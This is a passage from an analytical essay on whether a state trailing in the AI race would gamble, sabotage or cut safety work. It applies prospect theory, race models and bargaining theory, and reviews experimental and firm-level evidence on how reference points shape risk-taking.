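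Imai and colleagues combined 812 estimates of the other parameters from 166 papers. Their averages imply exponents of about 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses, compared with the 1992 estimate of 0.88 for both, so diminishing sensitivity is stronger than in the example.

A trailing power that takes its current position as the reference point will turn down the even gamble whenever it gives losses more weight than gains, because success and failure are equally far from that point.

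A power that takes past parity as its reference point refuses the gamble under some assumptions and accepts it under others. With plain probabilities, it accepts if its loss aversion coefficient is below about 1.59, and with weighted probabilities, if the coefficient is below about 2.17. The average that Brown and colleagues found lies between those figures, so at that average the choice depends on how the power weighs an even chance. If loss aversion stays at 2.25 but the exponents change to the newer averages, the power accepts with plain probabilities. The example gives no good reason to expect one choice over the other.

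Counting from 60 or 80, the power accepts at any level of loss aversion. Every outcome is then a loss or at best breaks even, so loss aversion multiplies both options equally and drops out. What matters is how quickly sensitivity to losses diminishes:

| Exponent for losses | Certainty equivalent of the even gamble, counting from 60 |
|---|---|
| 1 (no diminishing sensitivity) | 40 |
| 0.88 (1992 estimate) | 41.8 |
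| 0.71 (average of later studies) | 44.9 |
| 0.5 (Collins's worked examples) | 50 |

Collins chose an exponent of 0.5 to make his teaching examples easy to calculate, not because the evidence supports it. The table shows that a power measuring its position against its rival's score might be barely willing to gamble or very willing, depending on the exponent, which nobody has measured for governments. If each further loss hurts more than the last, as Linde and Sonnemans suspected after their Amsterdam experiment, the exponent is above 1 and the power refuses to gamble.

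The decision to gamble also depends on how much weight the power gives to an even chance of the bad outcome. With a reference point of 60, it gambles as long as that weight is below about 0.54. Booij found that people in the general population were pessimistic about probabilities for both gains and losses, which would make gambling less attractive. Imai and colleagues found little sign of pessimism or optimism on average.

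A power that sees its position as a loss refuses a small chance of ruin because it overweights small probabilities. Overweighting is the most dependable pattern Imai and colleagues examined, and they expect almost any similar future study to find it. But it may come from difficulty with the calculation rather than a real preference. They discuss experiments by Ryan Oprea in which people made the same kind of error in choices that were equally complicated but involved no risk. A government with analysts to do the arithmetic might overweight a 5% danger less than a student does. Its choice would then be closer to the plain-probability result, in which the power accepts the risk by a small margin.

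The estimates also vary a great deal between studies. The study features that Imai and colleagues recorded explained only about half of the variation in curvature and about a fifth of the variation in probability weighting. The best predictor was how the experimenters asked the question. Any prediction about a head of government that depends on the second decimal place of these estimates is therefore unreliable.

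A more basic doubt is that leaders may not compare options in anything like the way these tables do. *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* concluded that managers take risks, but not by weighing the average and spread of the possible outcomes. The example is therefore more useful for showing which features of a gamble should matter than for predicting what a leader will choose.

### Crash programmes

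Of the real options, a crash programme, in which a trailing power spends heavily and quickly to catch up, most resembles the even gamble. Failure would waste money and talented people's time but not destroy the country. Success could bring the trailing power level with its rival's present score or up to the standing it had planned to reach, and it would gamble from either reference point. Meta's spending after Llama 4 and China's chip investment funds fit this pattern.

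The gamble is less attractive to a power that expects its rival to have advanced by the time the programme delivers. A government that expects its rival to stay at 60 would see reaching 60 as a full recovery, while one that expects the rival to reach 80 would still see itself as well behind. A crash programme should therefore appeal most to leaders who think the rival is about to slow down, or who underestimate how fast it is improving. Leaders who expect the rival to pull further ahead could still want a programme, but the formulas suggest they would want a much bigger one.

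### Sabotage

Sabotage does nothing directly for the saboteur's own score, so it appeals mainly to a power that measures its position against its rival's trajectory, or one that thinks the rival's lead threatens its own 40 points. In the first case, suppose the rival is heading for 80 and sabotage has an even chance of holding it at 60. If the attack fails, the rival reaches 80 and retaliates, pushing the trailing power down to 20. Doing nothing leaves a gap of 40 points, success leaves a gap of 20, and failure leaves a gap of 60. These are the same distances as in the last row of the first table, so the attack is worth −57.0 and doing nothing −57.8, and the power narrowly prefers to attack.

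If there is also a 5% chance that the conflict escalates to nuclear war and leaves the trailing power with nothing, and its reference point stays at 80, the attack is worth −59.5 with plain probabilities and −58.1 with weighted ones. The power holds back either way, and would attack only if it ignored the chance of escalation. This result gives some support to the idea that nuclear weapons restrain a trailing power even when its losses tempt it to attack. The restraint is weaker if its leaders are confident that a cyberattack could never escalate.

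Both sides can also have reference points they have not reached. In *Cognitive Biases are Critical in Conflict Bargaining*, Maresca (2025) studies two sides that can either divide a disputed prize or fight over it. In the standard model, fighting uses up resources, so there are always some divisions that both sides prefer to conflict, called the bargaining range. Maresca shows that this range can disappear when each side's reference point is the whole prize, because any compromise is then a loss to both. Loss aversion alone can't cause this; it takes diminishing sensitivity or probability weighting, the same features that make the trailing power gamble when its reference point is 60.

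In one of Maresca's examples, the exponent is 0.83 and the loss aversion coefficient is 1.5. Fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.1, while losing the whole prize lowers it by 1.5. No deal is possible if each side's chance of winning is between about a third and two-thirds. The example applies loss aversion to the prize but not to the damage from fighting. If leaders also count wrecked data centres and dead soldiers as losses, some deals become acceptable again at even odds. The result therefore depends on leaders feeling the loss of the prize much more keenly than the damage from fighting.

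### Cutting safety work

Cutting safety work usually brings a likely but small gain in speed and a small chance of a disaster, such as losing control of an AI system, so it resembles the 5% gamble. Whatever their reference point, leaders can be expected to refuse it at fair odds if they have a definite figure for the danger and treat that figure as people treat stated odds, and to accept it if they ignore the danger. The reference point matters most between these extremes, where the gain in speed is large enough to tempt a power that measures gains and losses from its rival's position but not one that measures them from its own current position.

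If a power judged its losses only by the gap between its score and its rival's, it would see no loss in a disaster that took both scores to zero. Losing control of AI might cause such a disaster, because the harm might not stop at the border. No government would plausibly regard that as catching up, so leaders must also care about their own score. A reference point set by the rival can therefore be only part of what moves them.

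*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people who are behind behave when they can go faster by being less safe. It paired people online as rival companies, and the final analysis included 338 of them. In each round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and whoever was further ahead at the end won a prize. Each of the winner's Unsafe choices raised the chance that a setback would wipe out everything they had earned in the game. For a winner who always chose Unsafe, that chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

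People who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often than people who were ahead, but the evidence for this is weak. The effect was barely significant when Fernández Domingos and Han's statistical model took each player's first choice into account, and not significant when it didn't. It also seemed to vanish among players who had just chosen Unsafe. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the two predictions they had registered both failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference, and a separate test of people's attitudes to risk did not predict what they chose in the race.

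The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was that the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. That fits a reference point set by the rival, but it fits retaliation or a wish not to be overtaken equally well. The rules also gave players who were behind a reason to choose Unsafe that was unrelated to feeling a loss. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone who expected to lose the race risked little by choosing Unsafe.

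## Whether a loss frame is needed to explain what laggards do

An ice hockey team that is a goal down in the last minutes usually replaces its goalkeeper with an extra attacker. This makes it more likely to concede a goal than to score one, but losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one. The coach can make this choice without judging outcomes against a reference point. A power that trails in AI could gamble for the same kind of reason, if falling further behind would be little worse for it than staying behind.

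### A race in which the winner takes most

Suppose that if nothing changes, the trailing power's best AI system will score 40 on a test of capability and its rival's will score 60. The trailing power could switch to a crash programme with a 30% chance of reaching 65 and a 70% chance of reaching only 10. The programme's average score, 26.5, is much worse than 40. But suppose also that whoever scores higher gets benefits worth 80 and the other gets 20. The trailing power then gets 20 by carrying on as before and an average of 38 from the crash programme (0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 20). A power that cares only about its average benefit will switch. The rival, which will get 80 by carrying on, has no reason to gamble.

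If the two powers divided the benefits in proportion to their scores, the trailing power would get 40 by carrying on and an average of about 26 from the crash programme, so it would not switch. The gamble makes sense only because being slightly ahead brings much greater benefits than being slightly behind.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams gamble by skipping safety work. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its speed is its capability minus its safety level, and the fastest team builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works without causing a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds another team winning.

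Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ (delta). If Δ is smaller than e, the safety levels settle at:

leader's safety = Δ / e

trailing team's safety = Δ / e − Δ

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Trailing team's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% |

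In the second row, the trailing team gets 0.2 on average if it lets the leader win (a 40% chance of an outcome worth 0.5). Overtaking would also give it 0.2 on average, because it would have to cut its own safety to 0.2. The leader can't be any more careful without making overtaking the better choice for the trailing team. The trailing team is the more reckless of the two in every row, even though neither team in the model has a reference point.

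Enmity could still have a psychological source. A team might mind its rival's victory because the rival would then be dangerous, or because it judges its own position by comparing it with the rival's. The model's predictions are the same in both cases. EA Forum's *AI race* points out that the model applies to any technology where the first team to develop it gets a disproportionate share of the benefits and teams can speed up by being less careful.

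Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger rises when teams know more about one another's capabilities. A later study, *Information Hazards in AI Races*, shows that this knowledge can also lower the danger, because teams compete less when they discover they are far apart. If they discover they are close, they may cut corners to win.

### Why a leader might pause when a laggard would not

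Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, compare the two positions directly. Two states, a Frontrunner and a Laggard, each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. If a state that is racing wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI, which is a catastrophe for both. A state that pauses runs no such risk but gives up speed. When both make the same choice, the Frontrunner's chance of winning is:

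P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ / σ))

Δ is a state's lead, and σ is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. Racing against a state that has paused is equivalent to adding 0.15 to Δ.

With a lead of 0.2, an uncertainty of 0.1, and a prize that goes entirely to the winner, the formulas give the cost of losing control at which each state prefers to pause, expressed as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely.

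| | If the other state pauses | If the other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner | Pauses whatever the cost | 1.4 |
| Laggard | 3.6 | 16.4 |

If both states believe that losing control would be 2.5 times as bad as winning would be good, the Frontrunner pauses whatever the Laggard does, and the Laggard races. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Subversion. Racing while the Frontrunner pauses raises the Laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38% and creates about a 6% chance of catastrophe. Racing against a paused Laggard would raise the Frontrunner's chance of winning only from 88% to 97%, with a 15% risk of catastrophe. The Laggard gains more from racing and adds less danger simply because it is behind.

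The result depends on how much the loser keeps. If the loser gets 30% of the prize, the Laggard joins a pause at a cost of 2.2 instead of 3.6. The direction of this change matters more than the exact numbers, since the model comes from an unreviewed preprint and assumes that states choose only once and agree about the cost. Roussel and colleagues write that the Laggard becomes "desperate" when it is confident that superintelligence is possible, but nothing in their formulas represents desperation.

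In Tan's model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), fear of catastrophe slows neither side down, however large the catastrophe would be. Each side assumes that if it waits, its rival will release a dangerous system anyway. It therefore expects the same catastrophe whether it releases now or waits, so only the advantage of being first affects its choice.

The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about what one side's restraint can achieve. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses makes a catastrophe less likely, so how bad a catastrophe would be affects its choice. Tan describes a race already under way and treats the rival's speed as fixed. His assumption is reasonable for a power that is sure its rival will go ahead soon and just as unsafely, but too pessimistic for one whose rival would also slow down. In both models, a trailing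 power that calculates correctly and feels no loss can still take terrible risks.

### Preventive action and promises that won't last

Race models explain why a trailing power might hurry, but not why it would attack. Political scientists have an older explanation for that. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when some settlements would be better for both sides than war. One of his answers was that a state may be unable to commit itself to keeping an agreement. Robert Powell developed this answer in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), arguing that a large and rapid shift in power can make peace impossible even when both sides know everything relevant about each other.

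Suppose a trailing power and its rival are dividing benefits worth 100 a year for ten years. If they fight now, the trailing power has a 40% chance of winning all 1,000, and the war costs each side 50. Fighting is worth 350 to the trailing power and 550 to its rival. Both would prefer a deal that gives the trailing power 40 a year, or 400 in all, and its rival the other 600, so there is a bargaining range.

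Now suppose that after the first year the rival's AI will reduce the trailing power's chance of winning a war to 10%. The rival could then expect 760 of the remaining 900 by fighting, so it would leave the trailing power at most 140. Even if the rival also handed over the whole 100 in the first year, the trailing power would end up with at most 240, so it fights now. The rival could promise 40 a year, but both sides know it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger.

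The trailing power in this example fights as long as its chance of winning now is above 29%, even though it counts no outcome as a loss. But AI causes such a war only if it reduces the trailing power's chance of winning enough and fighting isn't too costly. If the rival's AI reduced that chance only to 35%, the trailing power could expect at least 265 over the last nine years by threatening to fight. With the first year's 100, peace could then be worth 365, more than the 350 from fighting. Peace is also better if war costs each side 350 instead of 50, because fighting now would be worth only 50.

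Nuclear weapons bear on both conditions. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not let a state destroy a well-protected nuclear force in a first strike, or defend itself completely against such a force. A state with such a force would then be extremely hard to conquer or coerce, even if it fell far behind in AI. If he is right, the shift in power is much smaller than talk of decisive advantage suggests, and an attack would do the attacker much more harm.

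Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the same volume, warns that what leaders believe about AI matters more than what it can do. He thinks a state that was losing the race might accept damage to its own AI industry in exchange for worse damage to its rival's. It might also try a cyberattack or sabotage that it expected nobody to trace, since threats of retaliation work poorly against an unidentified attacker. But attacks small enough to hide may also do little damage. Mueller adds that China might prefer the United States to develop the technology first, so that it could copy it and put it to better use, in which case China would have a reason not to sabotage American work.

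Burdette and Demelash (2025) study the question most directly, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They consider three ways in which AI could tempt a state into preventive war and judge the probability low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to start a war to preserve its monopoly on human-level AI than to stop a rival from getting one. That agrees with the record of attacks on nuclear programmes and is hard to reconcile with the idea that the feeling of falling behind is the main danger. A state that already has the monopoly would probably also know more clearly what it stood to lose.

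Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that policymakers who have never seen superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, which would make them less likely to attack. But they also point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that states might do so again to stop a rival gaining a decisive advantage. Other scholars have used prospect theory to explain American and Soviet choices in that crisis. Such different theories fit the same case, which suggests that a single crisis can do little to show which theory is right.

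Sabotage may not require anyone to be behind. Root's (2026) *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the United States and China as being in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. In the model, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but both sides sabotage each other. Adding the possibility of pre-emptive strikes or powerful new weapons makes the incentives worse.

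### Do findings about individuals apply to governments?

The rational explanations would matter less if we knew that governments behave as prospect theory predicts. The theory is well established for individuals. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating Patterns of Prospect Theory for Decision under Risk*, gave Kahneman and Tversky's original 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing only the currencies and amounts. The results replicated for 94% of the questions, though many effects were weaker than in 1979 and their strength varied between countries. Most of the choices were hypothetical, as in 1979.

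Prospect theory seems to apply to politicians too. Linde and Vis (2017), in *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, gave 46 members of the Dutch parliament choices between gambles and compared them with students. The politicians' choices departed from expected utility theory, the standard economic account in which people weigh final outcomes by their probabilities, and fit prospect theory better.

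Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2018), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave several decision problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and to ordinary citizens. One was a version of a problem about a disease that threatens 600 people. In the original, one programme saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. People usually choose the first. When that programme is described as letting 400 people die, they usually choose the gamble.

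The politicians' choices also depended strongly on the wording. They were more inclined than the citizens to keep investing in something that had already cost a lot, and to stick with whatever option the researchers described as the current policy. So political experience doesn't appear to protect people from these effects. But the politicians answered alone, about imaginary problems, with no opponent or advisers.

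Levy raised these differences long before researchers had tested politicians. In *Prospect Theory, Rational Choice, and International Relations* (1997), he concluded that the laboratory findings were fairly secure but that applying them to international politics was much harder. He called the way people choose a reference point "highly subjective, poorly understood, and basically unexplored". The experiments also offered people a guaranteed outcome to compare with the gamble. Wikisum's *Levy*, a set of graduate students' notes on the article, emphasises that foreign policy rarely offers a safe option, because doing nothing is risky too.

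Levy also raises the problem that prospect theory is about individuals, whereas governments decide in groups. Suppose five officials must choose between keeping 40 points and the even gamble between 20 and 60. Three judge the options against the rival's score of 60 and want to gamble, while two judge them against the current position and don't. The state gambles if the officials decide by majority vote, but not if they need a consensus to change course. Its behaviour then depends on its rules as much as on anyone's psychology, and an observer couldn't infer "China's reference point" from the decision because the officials don't share one.

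Prospect theory also treats the odds as given, but in a contest between states they depend on what the other side does. *Prospect Theory and Coercive Bargaining* deals with this by putting Tversky and Kahneman's value function into Fearon's bargaining model. It considers four kinds of reference point: a share that matches each side's power, an equal share, some version of the status quo, and the whole prize. How the two sides bargain depends on the combination of their reference points, and talks can fail even when neither side has secrets. But the shifts in power that Powell describes can cause the same failure, so a breakdown between well-informed rivals could fit either theory.

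*Loss Aversion and Foreign Policy Resolve* tests for loss aversion in government behaviour, using 100 trade disputes that the United States started under Section 301, a law that allows it to retaliate against unfair trade practices. American policymakers were more determined when they were trying to avoid a loss than when they were trying to win something new. This is better evidence than another student experiment, but lobbying could also explain the result. Companies that are losing existing customers know it and lobby hard, while companies that might gain from a newly opened market often don't yet know it. Determination in a trade dispute is also different from accepting a risk of disaster.

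### What firms do when they fall short

Firms provide many more cases than governments, and their results are easier to measure. Richard Cyert and James March argued in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that managers compare results with an aspiration level, the performance they regard as satisfactory. Researchers usually base this level on the firm's own past results or those of its competitors, which correspond roughly to past parity and the rival's trajectory. If results fall short, managers look for solutions and become more willing to make changes.

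Fiegenbaum and Thomas (1988), in *Attitudes Toward Risk and the Risk-Return Paradox*, used the accounts of American companies to compare each firm's profitability with its industry median. Among firms below the median, lower returns went with more variable returns, which looks like risk-taking by firms that are losing. Among firms above the median, higher returns went with more variable returns.

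This method has a serious flaw, because one bad year can lower a firm's average return and make its returns more variable even if no one chose a riskier strategy. For example, a firm that earns 10% a year for three years and then loses 30% in the fourth has a lower average return and more variable returns than a firm that earns 10% in all four years, but it may only have been unlucky.

*Testing a Causal Model of Corporate Risk Taking and Performance* (Bromiley, 1991) avoided much of this problem by looking at what happened afterwards. It measured risk by how much stock analysts disagreed about a firm's future earnings. Poor performance led to more risk, and more risk led to worse performance later, even after controlling for the firm's past performance. *Performance, Aspirations, and Risky Organizational Change* (Greve, 1998) examined when American radio stations change format, for example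 from country music to news. Stations became less likely to change as their audience rose relative to their own past audience or their competitors' audiences.

Kotiloglu, Chen and Lechler (2021) combined many such studies in a meta-analysis, *Organizational Responses to Performance Feedback*. Firms generally responded to their aspiration levels as the theory predicts, but the response varied with the kind of firm and action. Searching for new products or making an acquisition is also very different from gambling with the firm's survival.

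A serious danger may produce the opposite reaction. *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (Staw, Sandelands and Dutton, 1981) reviewed research on individuals, groups and organisations under threat, and argued that threatened organisations consider less information, concentrate authority at the top and fall back on what they already know how to do. OpenAI's retreat to its main product during the "code red" of December 2025 fits this pattern.

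*Less Likely to Fail* (Audia and Greve, 2006), a study of when Japanese shipbuilders expanded their factories, suggests how both reactions can occur. Small firms whose results fell below their aspiration level became less likely to expand, but large firms did not. A large firm can survive a failed investment that might bankrupt a small one. This is consistent with the behavior of the executives in Laughhunn and colleagues' experiment who became cautious when a loss could have ruined their company. By this reasoning, a small laboratory in Meta's position after Llama 4 might have retreated to the products it knew best.

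Some firms take risks when they're losing because other people will bear the cost. Suppose a firm is worth 80 and owes its creditors 100. If nothing changes, its shareholders get nothing. A gamble with an even chance of making the firm worth 140 or zero lowers its average value to 70 but gives the shareholders an average of 20. George Downs and David Rocke made a similar argument about leaders in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (1994). A leader who expects to lose office if a war ends badly may keep fighting even when victory is unlikely, because a worse defeat would harm the country more but leave the leader no worse off. A head of government or chief executive whose job depends on catching up in AI could be in the same position.

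### How to identify a frame without looking at the choice

It is circular to infer from a government's gamble that it saw its position as a loss and then use that loss to explain the gamble. An analyst can nearly always find a loss afterwards, because a trailing power's position can be measured against at least four levels, and only one of them makes it neutral. If the government had stayed cautious, the same analyst could have said that it had accepted its position, so no behaviour could count against the theory.

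To test whether a loss frame explains a choice, researchers need to establish the reference point from evidence separate from the choice. Rose McDermott tried to do this in *Risk-Taking in International Politics* (1998). She judged how risky each option was from the range of its possible outcomes. She judged whether American presidents were facing gains or losses from evidence such as opinion polls, economic conditions and events abroad. President Carter's position in the spring of 1980 was bad on most of these measures. Iran was holding American hostages, his popularity had fallen and he faced an election. He approved a rescue mission that failed, and eight servicemen died. President Eisenhower was in a much better position during the Suez crisis of 1956, and was cautious.

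Her method removes the most obvious circularity, but opinion polls measure the president's position, which may differ from how he saw it. Documents written before the decision are better evidence of his view, especially if their writers never expected the public to read them. Governments rarely release such papers quickly, but lawsuits sometimes make companies' papers public. In the dispute between Elon Musk and OpenAI, the parties published a January 2018 email in which Musk, then a co-chair, called OpenAI "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Someone who knew nothing about OpenAI's later decisions could read that email and record that Musk's reference point was a rival's trajectory.

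Even Musk's claim that OpenAI would certainly fail without drastic changes is not conclusive evidence of a loss frame. He wanted those changes, and predicting certain failure was a good way to get them. People who already want to gamble have a reason to use the language of loss, so a document that seems to explain their preference can be a product of it. Musk also warned that everyone except Google would become irrelevant, but a person with no reference point would write the same thing if they thought the winner would take everything.

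A careful study would collect documents from before the decision and remove any mention of what happened next. Two or more readers would then independently record what level each document's author compares the present with, and the researchers would report how often the readers agreed. They would do the same for governments that had a similar grievance but took no risk, such as France in the decades after 1871, because studying only governments that gambled can't show whether a sense of loss makes gambling more likely.

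For AI, researchers could do much of this in advance by recording which comparisons appear in Chinese plans and speeches, or in American companies' reports to investors, and what each theory predicts. The weakness would be relying on public documents, since a government's published target may reflect what it wants its officials to work towards more than what its leaders would feel as a loss.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

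Levy points out that if everyone measured gains and losses from the status quo, loss aversion could be fitted into expected utility theory by drawing a different utility curve. A choice that changes when only the frame changes is much harder to fit into the theory. The most useful observations are therefore cases where a trailing power's reference point changes but its prospects don't, or the reverse.

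| What happens | If the winner's prize drives the gamble | If fear of the rival's growing power drives it | If a loss frame drives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The power misses a public target, but its prospects don't change | No effect | No effect | More gambling, if the target is the reference point |
| Time passes after a setback and nothing else changes | No effect | No effect | Less gambling as the power adapts |
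| Followers become able to copy the leader cheaply, but the gap stays visible | Less gambling | Less pressure to attack | Little effect, if the rival is the reference point |
| The rival stops advancing but stays ahead | Depends on whether the race can still be won | Much less pressure to attack | The sense of loss remains |
| The power falls very far behind | It gives up the race | Depends on what the rival could do to it | It may want a larger gamble |

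The third and fourth rows are probably the most informative for states. If American companies slowed down, as Amodei has proposed, China would still be behind. A Chinese government that feared what American AI might become would have much less reason for drastic action. But one that minded being second would still mind, and might find a crash programme even more attractive because it could then hope to catch up.

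If leaders went to war despite privately putting their chances of success well below the level that would justify it, that would also be evidence for a loss frame, provided they didn't stand to gain personally from a desperate gamble. Historians can sometimes find such estimates in the archives.

The timing of an attack could help distinguish between the two main explanations for it. A state that fears a rival's growing power should attack before the rival becomes too strong, while a state in the loss domain should attack soon after a disappointment. In AI the two moments could easily coincide, because a state that learns its rival has pulled ahead also learns that the rival may soon be too far ahead to catch.

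Companies offer more opportunities than states to make these comparisons, because they publish release dates and targets, often miss them, and face similar competition at the same time as several others. Researchers could compare a company that has just missed an announced target with one that is equally far behind but never announced a target. If the first then spends less time testing its next model before release, and the second doesn't, the prize for winning can't explain the difference. Pressure from investors might, since a chief executive who has broken a public promise may face more of it.

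## How the offer of a guaranteed share could move the reference point

In the examples so far, the trailing power keeps 40 points if it doesn't gamble. Suppose its rival now offers it 42 points for certain if it gives up the even gamble between 60 and 20. The offer might work because 42 is better than 40, without moving the reference point. Or 42 points might become the new reference point, from which the power judges the gamble, even before it accepts the offer. Or the power might accept, get used to having 42 points and come to regard them as its own.

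A better sure outcome can persuade any power, even one that doesn't judge outcomes against a reference point. The other two effects depend on psychology, and they could make a modest offer much more durable than its size suggests.

### A better sure outcome

If the trailing power measures its position against its rival's 60 points, it values the even gamble at −28.9 with plain probabilities, the same as a sure 41.8 points. It values an offer of 42 at −28.6, so it narrowly accepts. With weighted probabilities, it would need 43.7 points and would turn down 42. A power that compared only averages would accept anything above 40. The comparison with its rival therefore raises the smallest offer the trailing power would accept by about two to four points.

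The guarantee has to depend on the trailing power not gambling. If the rival promised 42 points whatever happened, a failed gamble would leave the trailing power with 42 instead of 20. It could then try for 60 without risking ending up with less than 42, and the guarantee would encourage the gamble it was meant to prevent. An unconditional promise works better when the danger is a loss that no promise could compensate for. In Roussel and colleagues' model, for example, a share for the loser makes the Laggard more willing to pause, because racing risks a catastrophe that would ruin both states.

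An experiment on failed negotiations suggests that more matters than the size of the sure outcome. In *Prospect Theory, Fairness, and the Escalation of Conflict at Negotiation Impasse*, Miettinen, Ropponen and Sääskilahti (2019) had 316 students in Jena negotiate in pairs over 200 units of experimental money. If a pair failed to agree, one student got 10 and the other kept 200. The disadvantaged student could accept this or escalate, which cost both of them money but offered a chance of winning 80 from the other.

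In one version, escalating cost each side 58 and succeeded 70% of the time. Success left the disadvantaged student with 32 and the opponent with 62, while failure left them with −48 and 142. Escalating gave the disadvantaged student 8 on average, less than the 10 from accepting, but students escalated more than half the time. They escalated less when the researchers replaced the lottery with its average results, a certain 8 for the disadvantaged student and 86 for the opponent.

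These choices make sense if the students judged their position by the gap between them. Accepting the offer and escalating unsuccessfully both left a gap of 190, while escalating successfully reduced it to 30, so a student who cared only about the gap had nothing to lose by escalating. Linde and Sonnemans found the opposite in Amsterdam, where people were more cautious when a partner earned more. In Jena the students had just failed to reach a deal with the other person over the money, and anger about that may explain some of the difference. Either way, an offer that leaves a wide gap could fail even if it is worth more than the gamble on average.

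### The offer as the level of comparison

If the trailing power takes the 42 points on offer as its reference point, accepting is worth zero. The gamble then offers a gain of 18 or a loss of 22 and is worth −10.7, so the choice is no longer close and the power prefers to accept. About 30% of the people in the Moldovan experiment seemed to use the best payoff they could be sure of as their reference point.

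Mellers and Yin (2023) propose in *Reference-Point Theory* that whenever people choose between a gamble and a sure thing, the sure thing is the reference point. They argue that people can feel good or bad about the reference point, and that this feeling affects whether they gamble. In the 1992 theory, a reference point is neutral by definition.

Mellers and Yin measure feelings on a scale from −5 (extremely bad) to +5 (extremely good). Suppose a person rates the gamble's best outcome at +4 and its worst at −4. If she thinks both equally likely, the gamble as a whole feels like 0. If she rates the sure thing at +2, the worst outcome is six steps below it and the best is only two above, so she keeps the sure thing. If she rates it at −2, the best outcome is six steps above it and the worst is only two below, so she gambles. Mellers and Yin use "gain-seeking" for people who respond more strongly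 to improvement.

They ran three online studies. In one, people chose between a sure job and a risky one that could turn out better or worse in salary, commuting time, winter temperature or safety. In another, people faced the problem about a disease that threatens 600 people. In the last, people could take a bet with an even chance of winning or losing a sum between $5 and $500, or refuse it, which was the sure thing. The table shows how often people chose the sure thing.

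| Study | Participants | Felt good about the sure thing | Felt bad about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 776 | 80% | 56% |
| Disease | 630 | 80% | 41% |
| Even bets | 1,200 | 80% | 36% |

In the disease study, 70% felt good about the sure programme when it was described as saving 200 people, but 79% felt bad about it when it was described as letting 400 people die. Likewise, a leader might describe an offer as 42 guaranteed points, but the trailing power's newspapers might describe it as 18 points less than the rival has.

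Mellers and Yin's theory correctly predicted 85% of the choices in the jobs study and 83% in the disease study, compared with 74% and 73% for prospect theory. The comparison favors their theory because it uses each person's own ratings of the two options, while the prospect theory prediction was the same for everyone given the same description. In the jobs study, people also chose first and rated afterwards, so some may have rated an option highly because they had just picked it. The rating scale may also produce part of the pattern, because someone who rates the sure thing at −3 has only two steps left below it and eight above. All the choices were hypothetical, so the studies support the idea that people who dislike a sure outcome gamble more, but not any particular estimate of how much more.

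### The agreement as a possession

After the trailing power accepts 42 points, its position may slip, for example because AI brings in less than both sides expected or because the rival is late in delivering part of the share. If the gamble between 60 and 20 is still available, the size of the drop that would lead the power to gamble depends on how far its reference point has moved.

| Reference point after accepting | The power gambles if its position falls below |
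|---|---|
| 60 (it still counts from its rival's score) | 41.8 |
| 52.4 (it has moved 42% of the way to 42) | 39.7 |
| 42 (it has fully adapted) | 36.1 |

A power that still measures gains and losses from 60 points will reopen the choice after its share slips by 0.2 points, while one that has fully adapted to the deal can lose almost six points before it gambles. With weighted probabilities, the power would have needed 43.7 points to sign. If it accepted 44 and fully adapted, it would keep the deal until its share fell to about 37.4.

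The middle row uses the smallest adjustment to a loss that Arkes and colleagues found. This choice is debatable, because the trailing power has gained two points. But to adapt fully, it has to lower its reference point by 18 points, which is more like getting used to a loss, and people seem to adapt to losses more slowly than to gains.

There is some reason to think an accepted share would come to be treated as a possession. People often ask much more for something they own than they would have paid to get it. *Overcoming the Loss Aversion Obstacle in Negotiation* (Livneh, 2020) suggests that this endowment effect may come partly from loss aversion. Negotiators also use earlier agreements as reference points. For *How, when and why do negotiators use reference points?*, Mann, Warsitzka and colleagues interviewed 58 experienced German negotiators from business, politics and industrial relations.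 A sales manager in the food industry called one deal unsuccessful, although the price was acceptable, because the company lost volume compared with the previous agreement.

The same interviews are weaker evidence that an agreement replaces every other standard. Mann and colleagues found 14 types of reference point, including the negotiator's own goals, the other side's earlier proposals and the expectations of the people being represented. Negotiators often switched between them. One mayor considered a negotiation successful because the result was better than the other side's first offer. A leader that first offered 38 and then 42 might therefore get a warmer response than one that offered 42 at once, unless the trailing power saw through the tactic.

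### What makes people accept a contract's terms

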